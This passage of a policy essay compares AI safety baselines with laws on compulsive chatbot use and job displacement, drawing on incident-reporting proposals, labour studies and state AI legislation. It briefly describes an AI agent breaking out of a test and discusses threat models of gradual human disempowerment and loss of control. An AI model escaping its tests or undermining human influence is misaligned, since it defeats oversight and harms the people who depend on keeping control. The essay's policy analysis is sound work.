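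The later steps are much less certain. Earlier machines took over some tasks and left others to people, and it is only a forecast that AI will eventually take over nearly all of them. It is also unclear why people would let this happen. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind include only feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out organized resistance. Displaced workers, for example, might form a party and vote the government out. He also thinks fear of advanced AI could cause major conflict before the technology arrives. Kulveit and colleagues reply in part that AI surveillance and automated police could make protest less effective. Nobody knows which side would win, and a violent conflict over AI could itself be a catastrophe.

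The loss would also have to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of meaningful influence as disempowerment only if people never again have a realistic way to recover it. A country where half the clerks have lost their jobs, but where voters can still replace the government and restrict AI, doesn't meet this test. Evidence of layoffs is therefore not evidence of disempowerment in this sense, and neither is evidence that chatbots distort people's judgment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines such distortion in real chatbot use but distinguishes it from the more permanent and structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

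If the argument is right, the kind of help displaced workers receive matters a great deal, because a monthly payment would feed them but make them dependent on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues would tax AI revenue to support people and to subsidize human participation in important sectors, and would require human oversight of critical decisions. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, since companies and countries would profit from getting around them. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. A legislator who includes job displacement in the baseline for this reason would need to offer much more than retraining.

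### One reporting system for several harms

Laws against different harms can use the same tools. An auditor can test a chatbot for advice on making pathogens and for tricks that keep minors online. Whistleblower protection can cover an engineer who reports either problem. A duty of care, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, can also apply to both. Incident reporting is a good test of how much these laws can share.

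Suppose AI companies have to report serious incidents to one national office. One company reports that an agent broke out of a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Another reports that several people were hospitalized after long conversations with its companion chatbot. In both cases the office needs a description of the model and what went wrong, a deadline for the report, and the power to demand records. If both companies built their products on the same model, the office might also find a common fault that neither company could see alone.

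Most countries would have to build an incident-reporting system almost from nothing. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an international report with co-leaders in Beijing and Cambridge, assesses 24 countries and finds that fewer than 30% of them, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A country that has to set up an office anyway can design it to handle several kinds of harm at little extra cost.

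Running the office would be harder. The Conference cites an OECD count of about 4,600 AI incidents and hazards in media reports in 2025, or nearly 13 a day. These included deepfake fraud and disputes over automated decisions. Companies presumably know of many more cases that never reach the news. If five analysts read all the reports in the order they arrive, a report of an escaped agent could wait behind hundreds of fraud cases, so the office would need a separate queue for possible catastrophes. It would also need different secrecy rules for different incidents, because parents should hear quickly about a dangerous chatbot, while criminals shouldn't learn how an agent broke into a company before others have fixed the same weakness.

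Incident reporting is of little use for detecting job displacement. As the Conference points out, effects on employment and education tend to accumulate "rather than appearing in a single incident". If 5,000 companies each hire two fewer trainees because of AI, 10,000 openings disappear, but none of the companies has an incident to report. The AI's developer may not know that hiring has fallen. A government needs surveys and payroll records to find the missing jobs.

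A duty of care would also do little about job losses, since an AI that replaces workers has done what its owner wanted and no one has been careless. A whistleblower could reveal that an employer lied about the reason for a layoff, but most layoffs involve no such secret. Shared tools are therefore a good reason to address catastrophic risks and chatbot harms in one law, but they don't give much reason to include job losses.

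### Amodei's division of labor

Because jobs policy needs different tools, different people can also handle it. A labor ministry can help displaced workers while a consumer regulator investigates chatbots and a security agency tests frontier models. Moving a labor economist to the security agency would do almost nothing to prevent a pandemic. But the consumer regulator and the security agency might compete for the same engineers, and all three bodies need money and laws from the same legislature.

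In his June 2026 essay, Amodei compares frontier models to airplanes, which have to pass technical tests before they carry passengers. But under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a model's release only because of the four dangers in Anthropic's framework, which include biological weapons and loss of control. Companies would have to report safety incidents in the same four areas.

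Amodei deals with jobs separately and wouldn't let the government block a model because it might replace workers. He would have governments collect better data on displacement and offer employers tax incentives to avoid layoffs. They could also fund training and wage insurance, which makes up the difference when someone has to take a lower-paying job. A clerk whose annual pay fell from $60,000 to $45,000 would get $15,000 under full coverage. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labor, he would add long-term income support, perhaps paid for by taxes on AI companies or a higher tax on capital gains.

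The rest of his program is broader still. He wants regulators to prepare for a surge of drugs developed with AI. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stop governments from buying Americans' personal data for mass surveillance. He also wants democracies to share advanced chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. But he proposes nothing on compulsive use, so his program leaves out one of the two wider aims.

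A narrow blocking power suits Amodei's company, Anthropic, because officials could never block its models for eliminating jobs, but there are also good reasons for it. Officials who could block a model for any social harm could more easily punish a company they disliked, and Amodei asks for protection against political favoritism. Evaluators can also test whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, but they can't test how many jobs it will eliminate once thousands of companies adopt it.

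This division makes sense even if job loss can lead to catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from job loss to people being unable to afford to survive. Much of the remedy it describes comes after AI systems are released, and involves managing how society adopts them and making sure people's needs are met. A labor or welfare ministry can do more of that work than a model evaluator can.

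Amodei's income support would still worry Kulveit and colleagues, because it could leave people dependent on the state. His proposals on state power address part of this problem. For example, he wants autonomous weapons to respond to court orders and legislation instead of blindly following commands, which could replace some of the protection people now get from soldiers who refuse unlawful orders. But a government that no longer needed its citizens might not keep such a rule.

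### Can a baseline include everything?

The main objection to pursuing the aims together is that a baseline that includes everything cannot be measured or agreed on. If polarization and job loss count because they might contribute to a catastrophe, bad schools could count too, since they might make voters easier to mislead. No official could say when the government had reached such a baseline. It would also lose the broad support a minimum is supposed to attract, because people who agree about preventing pandemics disagree about taxes, schools and speech.

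Amodei describes a related problem with Anthropic's own safety policy. He warns that when a list of requirements is rigid, some that hardly matter can take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. The 95% is a rough illustration, but the problem would probably get worse with every social aim that legislators added.

One reply is that a baseline could cover the loss of human influence without covering every lost job. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labor's share of the economy, AI's share, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. But they give no figure at which any of these becomes dangerous, and they list such tipping points among the open research questions. Wages might not give a warning either, because in a simplified model they present, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has automated every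 task.

People would also disagree about what to measure. One voter might welcome an AI tax inspector because it can't take bribes, while another might see it as a step toward a government that doesn't need people.

As supporters of a broad baseline can also point out, nobody can measure the chance of fifty deaths very well. But evaluators can at least test a particular model for a dangerous ability before its release, while they can't learn from any one model whether a whole society is losing its leverage.

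The best reply is that governments can pursue several aims together without putting them all in the baseline. A broad law could let a regulator block models only for catastrophic risk, and deal with chatbots and jobs in separate chapters with their own rules. So the strong objection to a broad baseline gives little reason to reject a broad program. This may not satisfy someone who fears gradual disempowerment, because the baseline could still override job protections whenever the two conflicted. She could instead ask for a second, more specific minimum, such as a rule that people must keep the final say in courts, the police and the army. Officials could check compliance with that rule much more easily than whether society as a whole still served human interests.

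### Ranking by urgency and consequences

The World Internet Conference sets priorities without a fixed order of aims, ranking situations by urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how little time remains to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it could last and whether anyone could reverse it. The table shows the four kinds of response, with invented examples.

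| Urgency | Potential consequences | Main response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Fairly localized | Contain the harm quickly | Criminals clone voices to defraud families |
| Lower | Widespread, building up gradually | Monitor for years and adjust early | Companies stop hiring trainees |
| High | Widespread and hard to reverse | Test before release and keep ways to intervene | A model can help design a pathogen |
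| Lower | Localized and easy to correct | Manage routinely and review periodically | A scheduling tool double-books meeting rooms |

These responses can mostly happen at the same time. Statisticians can track hiring while evaluators test a model for knowledge of pathogens. A harm can also move from one row to another, so the Conference recommends regular reviews. Routine management might be enough if a few people used a chatbot compulsively, but a regulator would have to act quickly if an update made it much harder for millions of teenagers to stop. A fixed order adapts less easily, because a law that puts preventing catastrophe first in 2026 would still do so in 2030, even if job losses had become a national emergency.

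The ranking is much less helpful when officials disagree about urgency. The Conference sets no numerical thresholds, and the three parts of urgency can conflict. AI-designed pathogens have caused little or no harm so far, but there might be very little time to stop one. Officials would rank them low if they looked at past harm and high if they looked at the time available. Companies could exploit this disagreement at every review. The Conference also leaves out military uses of AI, so its ranking omits much of the rivalry between states that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen consider most important.

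The ranking also does not settle every conflict over staff. The same ten experts might be needed at the same time to respond to a wave of AI fraud and to test a possibly dangerous new model. Both are urgent, and the Conference gives no rule for how much fraud would justify delaying the test. A legislature could solve part of this problem by requiring the test before any release and using the ranking for everything else. The experts could then deal with the fraud first, but the company could not release the model until they had tested it.

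## Whether compulsive use and job loss can wait

Officials who disagree about how urgent an aim is can ask how large the harm is now, how fast it is growing, whether later help can repair it, and whether a law passed two years from now would still work.

The harm from delaying a law depends on how fast new cases are growing, what share of them the law would prevent, and how many leave lasting harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 teenagers start using chatbots compulsively this year and another 150,000 do next year. A law would prevent a fifth of these cases, and half of all cases leave lasting harm. Passing the law two years late would then lead to 250,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 25,000 avoidable cases of lasting harm. If new cases stayed at 100,000 a year, the figure would be 20,000. If the law prevented half of the cases instead of a fifth, it would be 62,500. Postponing a law that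 prevents very few cases therefore does little harm, even when the number of new cases is growing fast.

### Measuring compulsive use

Researchers usually measure compulsive use with questionnaires. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, includes the statement "I find it difficult to control my use of AI chatbots" and others about lost sleep, procrastination and damaged relationships. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) uses the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which is based on older measures of problematic internet use, smartphone use and gaming. People who score high on it also tend to report depression and distress, though this doesn't show which came first.

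*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) applies the psychiatrist Aviel Goodman's 1990 definition of addiction to AI. Under this definition, a person is addicted if they repeatedly fail to control a behavior and continue it despite serious harm. Hours of use don't establish either condition. A student who talks to a chatbot for only forty minutes a night may be unable to skip a night before an exam.

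*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* suggests that why people use AI, especially if it is for company or to escape their feelings, may matter more than how much they use it. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a survey of 529 members of Chinese online communities in which emotional attachment predicted addiction better than how absorbing people found the chatbot. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) cites research in which people who used chatbots mainly to look things up reported greater well-being. It distinguishes addiction to role-play, to artificial companions and to endless questioning. A daily time limit would treat all of these alike and also stop people whose heavy use does them no harm.

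People may depend on chatbots without the damage to the rest of their lives that makes use compulsive. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, a study of young adults, the median answer on lost sleep, damaged relationships and difficulty controlling use was the lowest of four options for both dependent and non-dependent participants. A minority could still have serious problems that the medians don't show. Critics cited in *The AI Genie Phenomenon* doubt there is enough evidence of such damage to speak of addiction, and as of 2026 neither of the two main psychiatric diagnostic manuals lists AI addiction.

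### What OpenAI's figures and the MIT trial show

OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The estimate comes from OpenAI's October 2025 post, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 700 million users in mid-2025, so each 0.15% estimate corresponds to roughly a million people a week.

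The two estimates show how many vulnerable people ChatGPT can reach with good or bad answers, but not how many it has harmed. People can be attached to ChatGPT without using it compulsively, and with so many users it would receive many messages about suicide even if it had no effect on anyone. OpenAI chose the definitions and ran the count itself, and outsiders cannot repeat the count without the company's data.

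*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which offers better evidence on cause and effect, though only on some questions. Nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three conversation types (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

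The voices at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users, especially those using the neutral voice. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent. Across all groups, participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, saw less of other people and depended on it more.

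That last result doesn't show that ChatGPT makes people lonely. The researchers assigned the voices and topics, but participants chose how long to talk. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have talked more. In a survey of almost 600 American users of AI friendship apps, cited by Chalkidis and Søgaard, loneliness and fear of other people's judgment were associated with addiction, which fits either explanation. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT left its users worse off overall.

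Four weeks may be too short for compulsive use to develop. According to *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, few studies have followed the same people for long enough, and even fewer have measured what came before the problem.

Nobody can say how fast compulsive use is growing, because no published count has repeated the same measure on the same kind of population every year. The opportunities for it are growing, though. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite two surveys, based mainly on anonymous Reddit posts, in which therapy and companionship rose from the second most common use of generative AI in 2024 to the first in 2025. They also cite a study by economists and OpenAI in which about 70% of ChatGPT use was unrelated to work. If the share of compulsive users stays the same, their number will grow with the number of users. But the share could fall as people get used to chatbots, or rise as companies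 make chatbots more engaging.

### Addiction and loss of skill as neglected risks

Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that AI companies and researchers overlook addiction and deskilling, the gradual loss of a skill that people stop practicing because AI does the work. They searched technical documents from seven leading developers, and the titles and abstracts of papers at major AI conferences, for keywords on a range of risks. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, only ten dealt with threats to thinking or mental health. They found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling.

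They suggest several reasons. Companies have to obey existing laws on discrimination and illegal content, while a less engaging chatbot would earn them less. Researchers can find a hateful sentence in a single reply but need months of conversations to see someone become dependent. Universities tend to follow the industry's interests because they rely on its models and computers.

The neglect is probably real, even though a keyword search misses papers that use other words, such as "overreliance". But a neglected risk can still be small. Chalkidis and Søgaard use studies of users to gauge the size of the risk, and they concede that most of these studies rely on self-reports from a single point in time.

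Chalkidis and Søgaard's evidence on skill is somewhat stronger, because some of the researchers they cite tested what people could do. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who look for growths in the bowel. Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in about 28% of examinations. After they had got used to working with AI, they found one in about 22% of the examinations they did without it. The patients or the workload may also have changed between the two periods. In another cited study, of 52 novice programmers, those with AI help understood the code less well and were worse at finding errors in it. A doctor can probably regain a skill with practice, but a novice who never acquired it would have to learn it for the first time.

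To prevent this, Chalkidis and Søgaard want chatbots to ask users more questions instead of delivering finished answers at once. They propose reminders to stop as a measure against addiction. Because addicted people will ignore reminders, they also propose time limits that shut the chatbot off. They say researchers still have to test whether these measures work.

### Can limits on chatbots come later?

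A time limit on chatbot use passed in 2028 would work about as well on that year's users as one passed in 2026, because companies run most popular chatbots on their own computers and can change them for everyone at once. The technology already exists, since free plans cut users off for several hours once they use up their allowance. However, companies can't change models that people have already downloaded.

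Delay harms the people who use chatbots in the meantime. A student who loses two years of school to a companion chatbot may catch up, but not easily. Delay can also make the eventual law harder to pass, because more people will have grown attached to what it restricts. When OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, users who were attached to it protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

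Suicide is different, because no later help can reverse a death. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite experiments in which chatbots failed to recognize a crisis or encouraged a delusion. A rule requiring chatbots to detect such conversations and direct people to human help would be short, and testers could check compliance by sending messages like those a person in crisis might write. Postponing that rule until researchers agree on what addiction is makes little sense. A general limit on teenagers' hours of use can wait more easily, since it might stop harmless use and nobody yet knows how much harm it would prevent.

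### The 19% gap among young workers

Payroll records show what is happening to jobs much more clearly than questionnaires show compulsive use. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from the American payroll company ADP to follow the same firms, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do. The exposed occupations include software development and customer service.

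They found no widespread job loss. Total employment in these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as it did in the less exposed ones (89 rather than 110 for every 100 workers in 2022). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

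Of every 100 young workers in the sample in 2022, about 57 were in the more exposed occupations and 43 in the others. By June 2026 those numbers were about 51 and 47, so the total had fallen only from 100 to 98. The 19% figure therefore does not mean that AI has cost 19% of young people their jobs. Someone who takes a warehouse job because no office will hire her may be worse off, but she is still employed, and she widens the gap between the two groups by lowering the first number and raising the second.

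The gap also comes from companies hiring fewer young people. Workers in exposed jobs were no more likely to leave or lose them than before. Policies that only help people who have lost a job would therefore miss graduates who were never hired.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors warn that their figures do not establish what AI has caused. They give several reasons for caution:

- Exposed jobs employ more college graduates, and the pandemic may have hurt the education of people now entering them. Comparing only the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, the gap among young workers is about 18 percentage points. It falls to 9 points after an adjustment for education. But AI may be best at exactly the knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.
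- Exposed jobs boomed in the pandemic. Since mid-2020 they have fallen about 30 points relative to the least exposed ones, and 13 of those points merely undid the boom.
- ADP's customers are not typical of American employers. From 2022 to 2024 the gap in the ADP sample was about 13 points on average, while in a national survey it was about 2 points and could have been zero.

On the other hand, the decline in young workers' employment is concentrated where people use AI to do a task for them, with no similar decline where people use it mainly to help with their own work. Neither the pandemic nor education obviously explains that pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues nonetheless say in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that they cannot yet definitively answer whether AI is responsible.

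By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four points in eleven months. At that pace it would reach almost 28% by mid-2028, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues make no forecast. The gap might level off once companies have automated the simpler tasks, since complex tasks are harder to automate, according to *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026).

### AI or remote work?

The main rival explanation is remote work. Managers have more trouble supervising and teaching new employees they never meet in person, so they may prefer to hire people who already know the job. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that economists have blamed AI for the effects of remote work because both affect the same occupations. Financial analysts, for example, can work from home and use AI, while carpenters can do little of either.

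To separate the effects of AI and remote work, Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. AI exposure and suitability for remote work each predicted a similar fall in the share of new hires who were junior. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but that of AI shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero. By 2025, the junior share of new hires among financial analysts had fallen by about five percentage points relative to carpenters.

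They also found that companies and regions that had actually advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired fewer juniors. The Harvard economist David Deming also favors remote work as an explanation. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), he points out that junior hiring started to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. *Class of 2026*, from the think tank Economic Policy Institute, notes that unemployment has risen among young people with and without degrees, although those without degrees are much less exposed to AI.

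Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation with Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work. The gap between the most and least exposed jobs shrank only from 18 to 15 points. They also copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted fewer young hires. They suspect the results conflict because one team used payrolls and the other used online résumés and advertisements. The teams also defined young workers differently, one by age and the other by job seniority.

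Neither explanation is established yet. Deming's point about timing is good evidence that something other than AI started the decline, but it doesn't explain why the gap kept growing until mid-2026. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, and they do not rule out large effects of AI on the labor market. Remote work and AI could both be responsible, in different years or at different companies.

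Whether remote work or AI is to blame affects the choice of remedy more than its urgency. If remote work is the cause, employers can bring juniors and their managers into the office on the same days. Lambert and Schindler acknowledge that governments would need to do much more if the cause is AI. A graduate without a job loses the same income either way, so legislators could act now on measures that would help in both cases, such as a subsidy for training new employees, and postpone AI taxes until they know more.

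The losses are partly reversible. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) studied Canadians who graduated during recessions and found that their earnings started about 9% lower, made up half of that gap within five years and caught up after about ten. In total, these graduates lost roughly 45% of one year's pay. But companies hire juniors again when a recession ends. If AI keeps doing the junior work, later graduates may never get the openings that let those Canadians recover, and companies will eventually run short of experienced staff.

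### Should AI safety put work first?

Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue in *Position: AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* that the field of AI safety itself should treat work as a priority, which goes further than asking governments to help graduates. They think the greatest immediate risk from AI may be the loss of people's agency and economic dignity at work. They accept that misuse and existential risks are pressing, but say safety researchers have neglected what happens to society in the meantime. They also share the worry that people who lose their work lose influence over governments.

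Hazra and her co-authors argue that AI can harm workers long before they lose a job. People usually save when they earn well and live off those savings when they don't, which works only if they can roughly predict their earnings. If AI makes careers unpredictable, workers have to save more and spend less even while employed, and those with little money cannot save enough. Counting layoffs would miss this harm. They also cite a study in which online job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% after ChatGPT appeared, and posts for creating images fell by 17% after image generators did.

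These figures show that some freelancers lost work quickly, but freelancers are the easiest workers to replace, since a client can just stop posting jobs. The figures are weak evidence about employees with contracts, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job loss three years later. Hazra and her co-authors don't compare the size of the harm with that of a catastrophe, so they give a reason to add job loss to the safety agenda, but not to put it above everything else there.

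They propose that governments support displaced workers and promote workers' interests in AI policy, and that companies open up their training data and pay royalties to the writers and artists whose work it contains. They also want better ways to detect AI-generated content and more groups involved when governments write the rules. Royalties can wait more easily than most of these measures, because a later law could still make companies pay for work they have already used, while a displaced worker may need money within weeks.

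### Why early displacement will look ordinary

Waiting for evidence is harder to justify if the evidence will be misleading. In the July 2025 essay *AI & Jobs*, Leicht expects AI to affect work in two phases.

In the first phase, AI does particular tasks better or more cheaply than people, but people still have to manage it or do the rest of the job. This resembles earlier waves of automation. Some workers lose out, but when software gets cheaper, customers may want so much more of it that the total amount of work grows. Services that AI can't speed up become relatively more expensive, so the people who provide them earn more. New kinds of jobs also appear. Leicht expected this phase within a year or two of writing.

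The second phase begins when AI can run whole projects on its own in most fields at once, so that displaced workers have nowhere to go. One company might then sell software that no human helped to write, while another sells accounting services produced the same way. Leicht guesses that this phase will come perhaps five years after the first.

During the first phase of this sequence, employment stays high and the economy grows, so people who warned of mass displacement seem wrong. Legislators stop listening to them just as the time to prepare runs out. Leicht therefore advises people with such fears to say in advance that things will look normal at first. He also wants them to support ordinary help for displaced workers, because angry voters and a divided legislature would make larger reforms harder later.

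The ADP data fit his first phase, since total employment has grown and many young people seem to have found work in less exposed jobs. But the data fit a future without a second phase equally well, so they can't confirm his forecast. He needs an early sign that would distinguish the two futures, and one candidate is whether displaced workers still find other jobs. If hiring fell in exposed occupations and other occupations stopped growing too, the second phase might have begun, or the economy might have entered a recession.

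Early evidence can also exaggerate the lasting damage. According to *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), job losses show up before job creation. A government that judged AI by its first few years might therefore tax or restrict it too heavily.

### What has to start before the evidence is in

Data collection has to start early because a survey that starts in 2028 cannot reliably find out which companies were using AI for which tasks in 2026. In The Argument, the economist Pedro Serodio says that official statistics aren't designed to track such changes monthly. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked* quotes a call for detailed data on companies' use of AI, to separate its effects from those of remote work. Leicht would give the US Bureau of Labor Statistics the means to collect finer data, and would require AI companies to reveal how customers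 use their models to automate work. He points out that what Anthropic had published left out business customers, who are the most likely to automate jobs.

Compulsive use also takes time to study. Researchers could survey the same few thousand teenagers every six months and, with consent, compare their answers with records of their chatbot use. After two years they could see whether heavy use came before or after any loss of sleep. If researchers wait two years to begin, legislators in 2028 will know little more than they do now.

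The wage insurance that Amodei proposes also needs preparation. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) cites an estimate that an American program of this kind raised participants' chances of employment by 8% to 17% and largely paid for itself. It also cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. If that is right, a government could have only a few months between the first clear evidence and most of the layoffs. It would need forms, payroll records and payment systems already in place, which many governments found they lacked during the COVID-19 pandemic.

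But the American program served workers over 50 who had lost their jobs to foreign competition, and paid half the difference in wages up to a limit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no comparable gap among workers of that age. A 22-year-old who has never had a job has no earlier wage to insure. Wage insurance is therefore a sensible precaution against layoffs that may come, but it would do almost nothing about the shortage of openings that has already appeared. To address that shortage, a government would do better to test hiring or training subsidies in a few regions and compare the results with those elsewhere.

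Most larger measures can wait for evidence. Long-term income support, heavier taxes on AI companies and a shorter working week all cost a great deal if the second phase never comes, and a legislature can adopt them later. Public or widely shared ownership of AI companies is an exception. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, whom AI Frontiers cites, want governments to start experimenting with it now because spreading ownership across a whole population would take decades.

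The early steps on compulsive use and job loss require few of the experts who test frontier models. A government that puts minimum safety first can therefore start them immediately, unless money is so short that funding a survey would mean employing one fewer inspector.

| Question | Compulsive use | Job displacement |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the harm now? | Unknown. About 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened attachment, which is not the same thing | A 19% gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs, with AI's share of the blame in dispute; no widespread job loss |
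| How fast is it growing? | Unknown, though more people use chatbots for company and advice | The gap widened by four points in eleven months |
| Can later help repair it? | Often, but not deaths, and lost school years only in part | Partly. Graduates recover from recessions in about ten years, but AI may not let hiring recover |
| Would a law passed two years later still work? | Yes for time limits on hosted chatbots; too late for people in crisis before then | Yes for income support and taxes; too late for data on the missing years, and for wage insurance if a recession comes first |

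## Which order of laws is likely to produce a baseline

People who agree on what a baseline should contain still have to get it through a legislature. Several governments have already passed laws on catastrophic risk, chatbots or both. The table lists some of the main ones by date.

| Date | Law | Main aim | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 (in effect) | EU AI Act, prohibitions | Manipulation and rights | Bans some uses of AI, such as harmful manipulation and social scoring |
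| August 2, 2025 (in effect) | EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Catastrophic risk, transparency | Makes developers of the most capable models assess and reduce systemic risks |
| September 29, 2025 (signed) | California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Requires published safety frameworks and incident reports |
| October 13, 2025 (signed) | California SB 243 | Compulsive use, self-harm | Requires companion chatbots to respond to suicidal users and to remind minors to take breaks |
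| November 5, 2025 (in effect) | New York's law on AI companions | Self-harm, dependence | Requires similar protection for suicidal users and regular reminders that the companion is not human |
| December 2025 (signed) | New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | Requires safety frameworks and incident reports from January 1, 2027 |
| 2026 (passed) | Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | Requires disclosure of safety procedures and incident reports |
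| May 14, 2026 (signed) | Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI Act | Biased automated decisions | Requires notice to people whom such decisions affect |
| 2026 (signed) | Connecticut SB 5 | Several aims | Limits companion chatbots, adds AI to layoff notices, protects whistleblowers |
| July 15, 2026 (in effect) | China's rules on human-like AI services | Emotional dependence | Regulates chatbots that imitate human companions |

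None of these governments secured a baseline before turning to the wider aims. The European Union's ban on manipulation took effect six months before its duties for frontier models. California's governor signed SB 53 two weeks before SB 243, but both laws took effect on the same day. In New York, the rules on AI companions will have applied for more than a year when companies must start complying with the RAISE Act.

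The EU has come closest to setting a baseline. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a company to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict or withdraw its model. But companies still decide how much risk is acceptable, so the Commission would have to argue case by case that a company had accepted too much. The American laws on catastrophic risk are even further from setting a baseline because they mostly require disclosure.

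No government has yet reached the goal, so these laws can't show which order works best. But California and New York each passed a chatbot law and a frontier law within a year, which weakens the claim that a legislature must choose between the two. Action on job displacement has been slower. Of the laws in the table, only Connecticut's deals with layoffs, and it only requires employers to report them.

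### A narrow bill and the price of pre-emption

Legislators need to agree on only one subject to pass a narrow bill, so it can win votes from both parties. In return, technology companies have often wanted a single national rule in place of state laws.

Leicht argued well before the midterms, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, that safety advocates (people worried about frontier models) should take that deal. He expected them to gain on accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, because the public was becoming warier of AI. But he expected both camps to lose influence to groups concerned with jobs and children, which have far more voters behind them. A union has no particular reason to support a rule on pathogens if it can get a law that deals only with layoffs.

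Safety advocates could try to add their clauses to such a law. Leicht thinks the clauses would probably disappear in the final negotiations, when sponsors drop provisions to win the last few votes. Political spending makes this more likely. Leading the Future, a political fund set up by the investment firm a16z and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, started with $100 million. It might not be able to defeat a popular child safety bill, but it could press legislators to remove the frontier clauses, which few voters would miss.

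Leicht therefore wants Congress to override a fairly broad range of state AI laws in exchange for narrow but strong federal rules on frontier models. He thinks safety advocates would need at least light testing before release, or some regulation of the companies themselves, because writing SB 53 into federal law would not be enough. They would also have to leave present harms out of the bill, because every addition would make the deal less attractive to industry.

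Such a deal would make the wider aims wait for Congress, and it could also stop states from pursuing some of them in the meantime. The student and the clerk could therefore lose state help in exchange for a baseline that protects everyone. Leicht suggests that Congress could address concerns such as child safety in separate bills. But the states would give up their powers when the deal became law, whether or not those bills ever passed.

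State legislators in both parties have objected to pre-emption. Broadband Breakfast reported that 203 of them, from 42 states, signed a letter in June 2026 against a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws. They warned that companies would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court. Fiefia, the Utah Republican, signed the letter and said at a panel that Keith covered, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns on family life and children, pointed out that Texas, Florida and Utah had led in holding AI companies accountable while Congress did little, according to WVIA's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026).

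Companies reply that fifty sets of rules are expensive. CCIA, the trade association that Schruers heads, estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. As Broadband Breakfast notes, the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. It is also a poor guide to the cost of frontier laws, because these apply to only a handful of very large developers, and California and New York already use the same definition of catastrophe. A national rule on frontier models alone would save those companies some paperwork. The larger savings would have to come from overriding laws on hiring, chatbots and other uses of AI, which explains why industry wants broad pre-emption.

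Whether the deal is worth making depends mostly on how strong the federal law is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that state laws now provide 4 units of protection against catastrophe and a strong federal law would provide 10. Without pre-emption, the federal law has a 30% chance of passing. The expected protection is then

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8.

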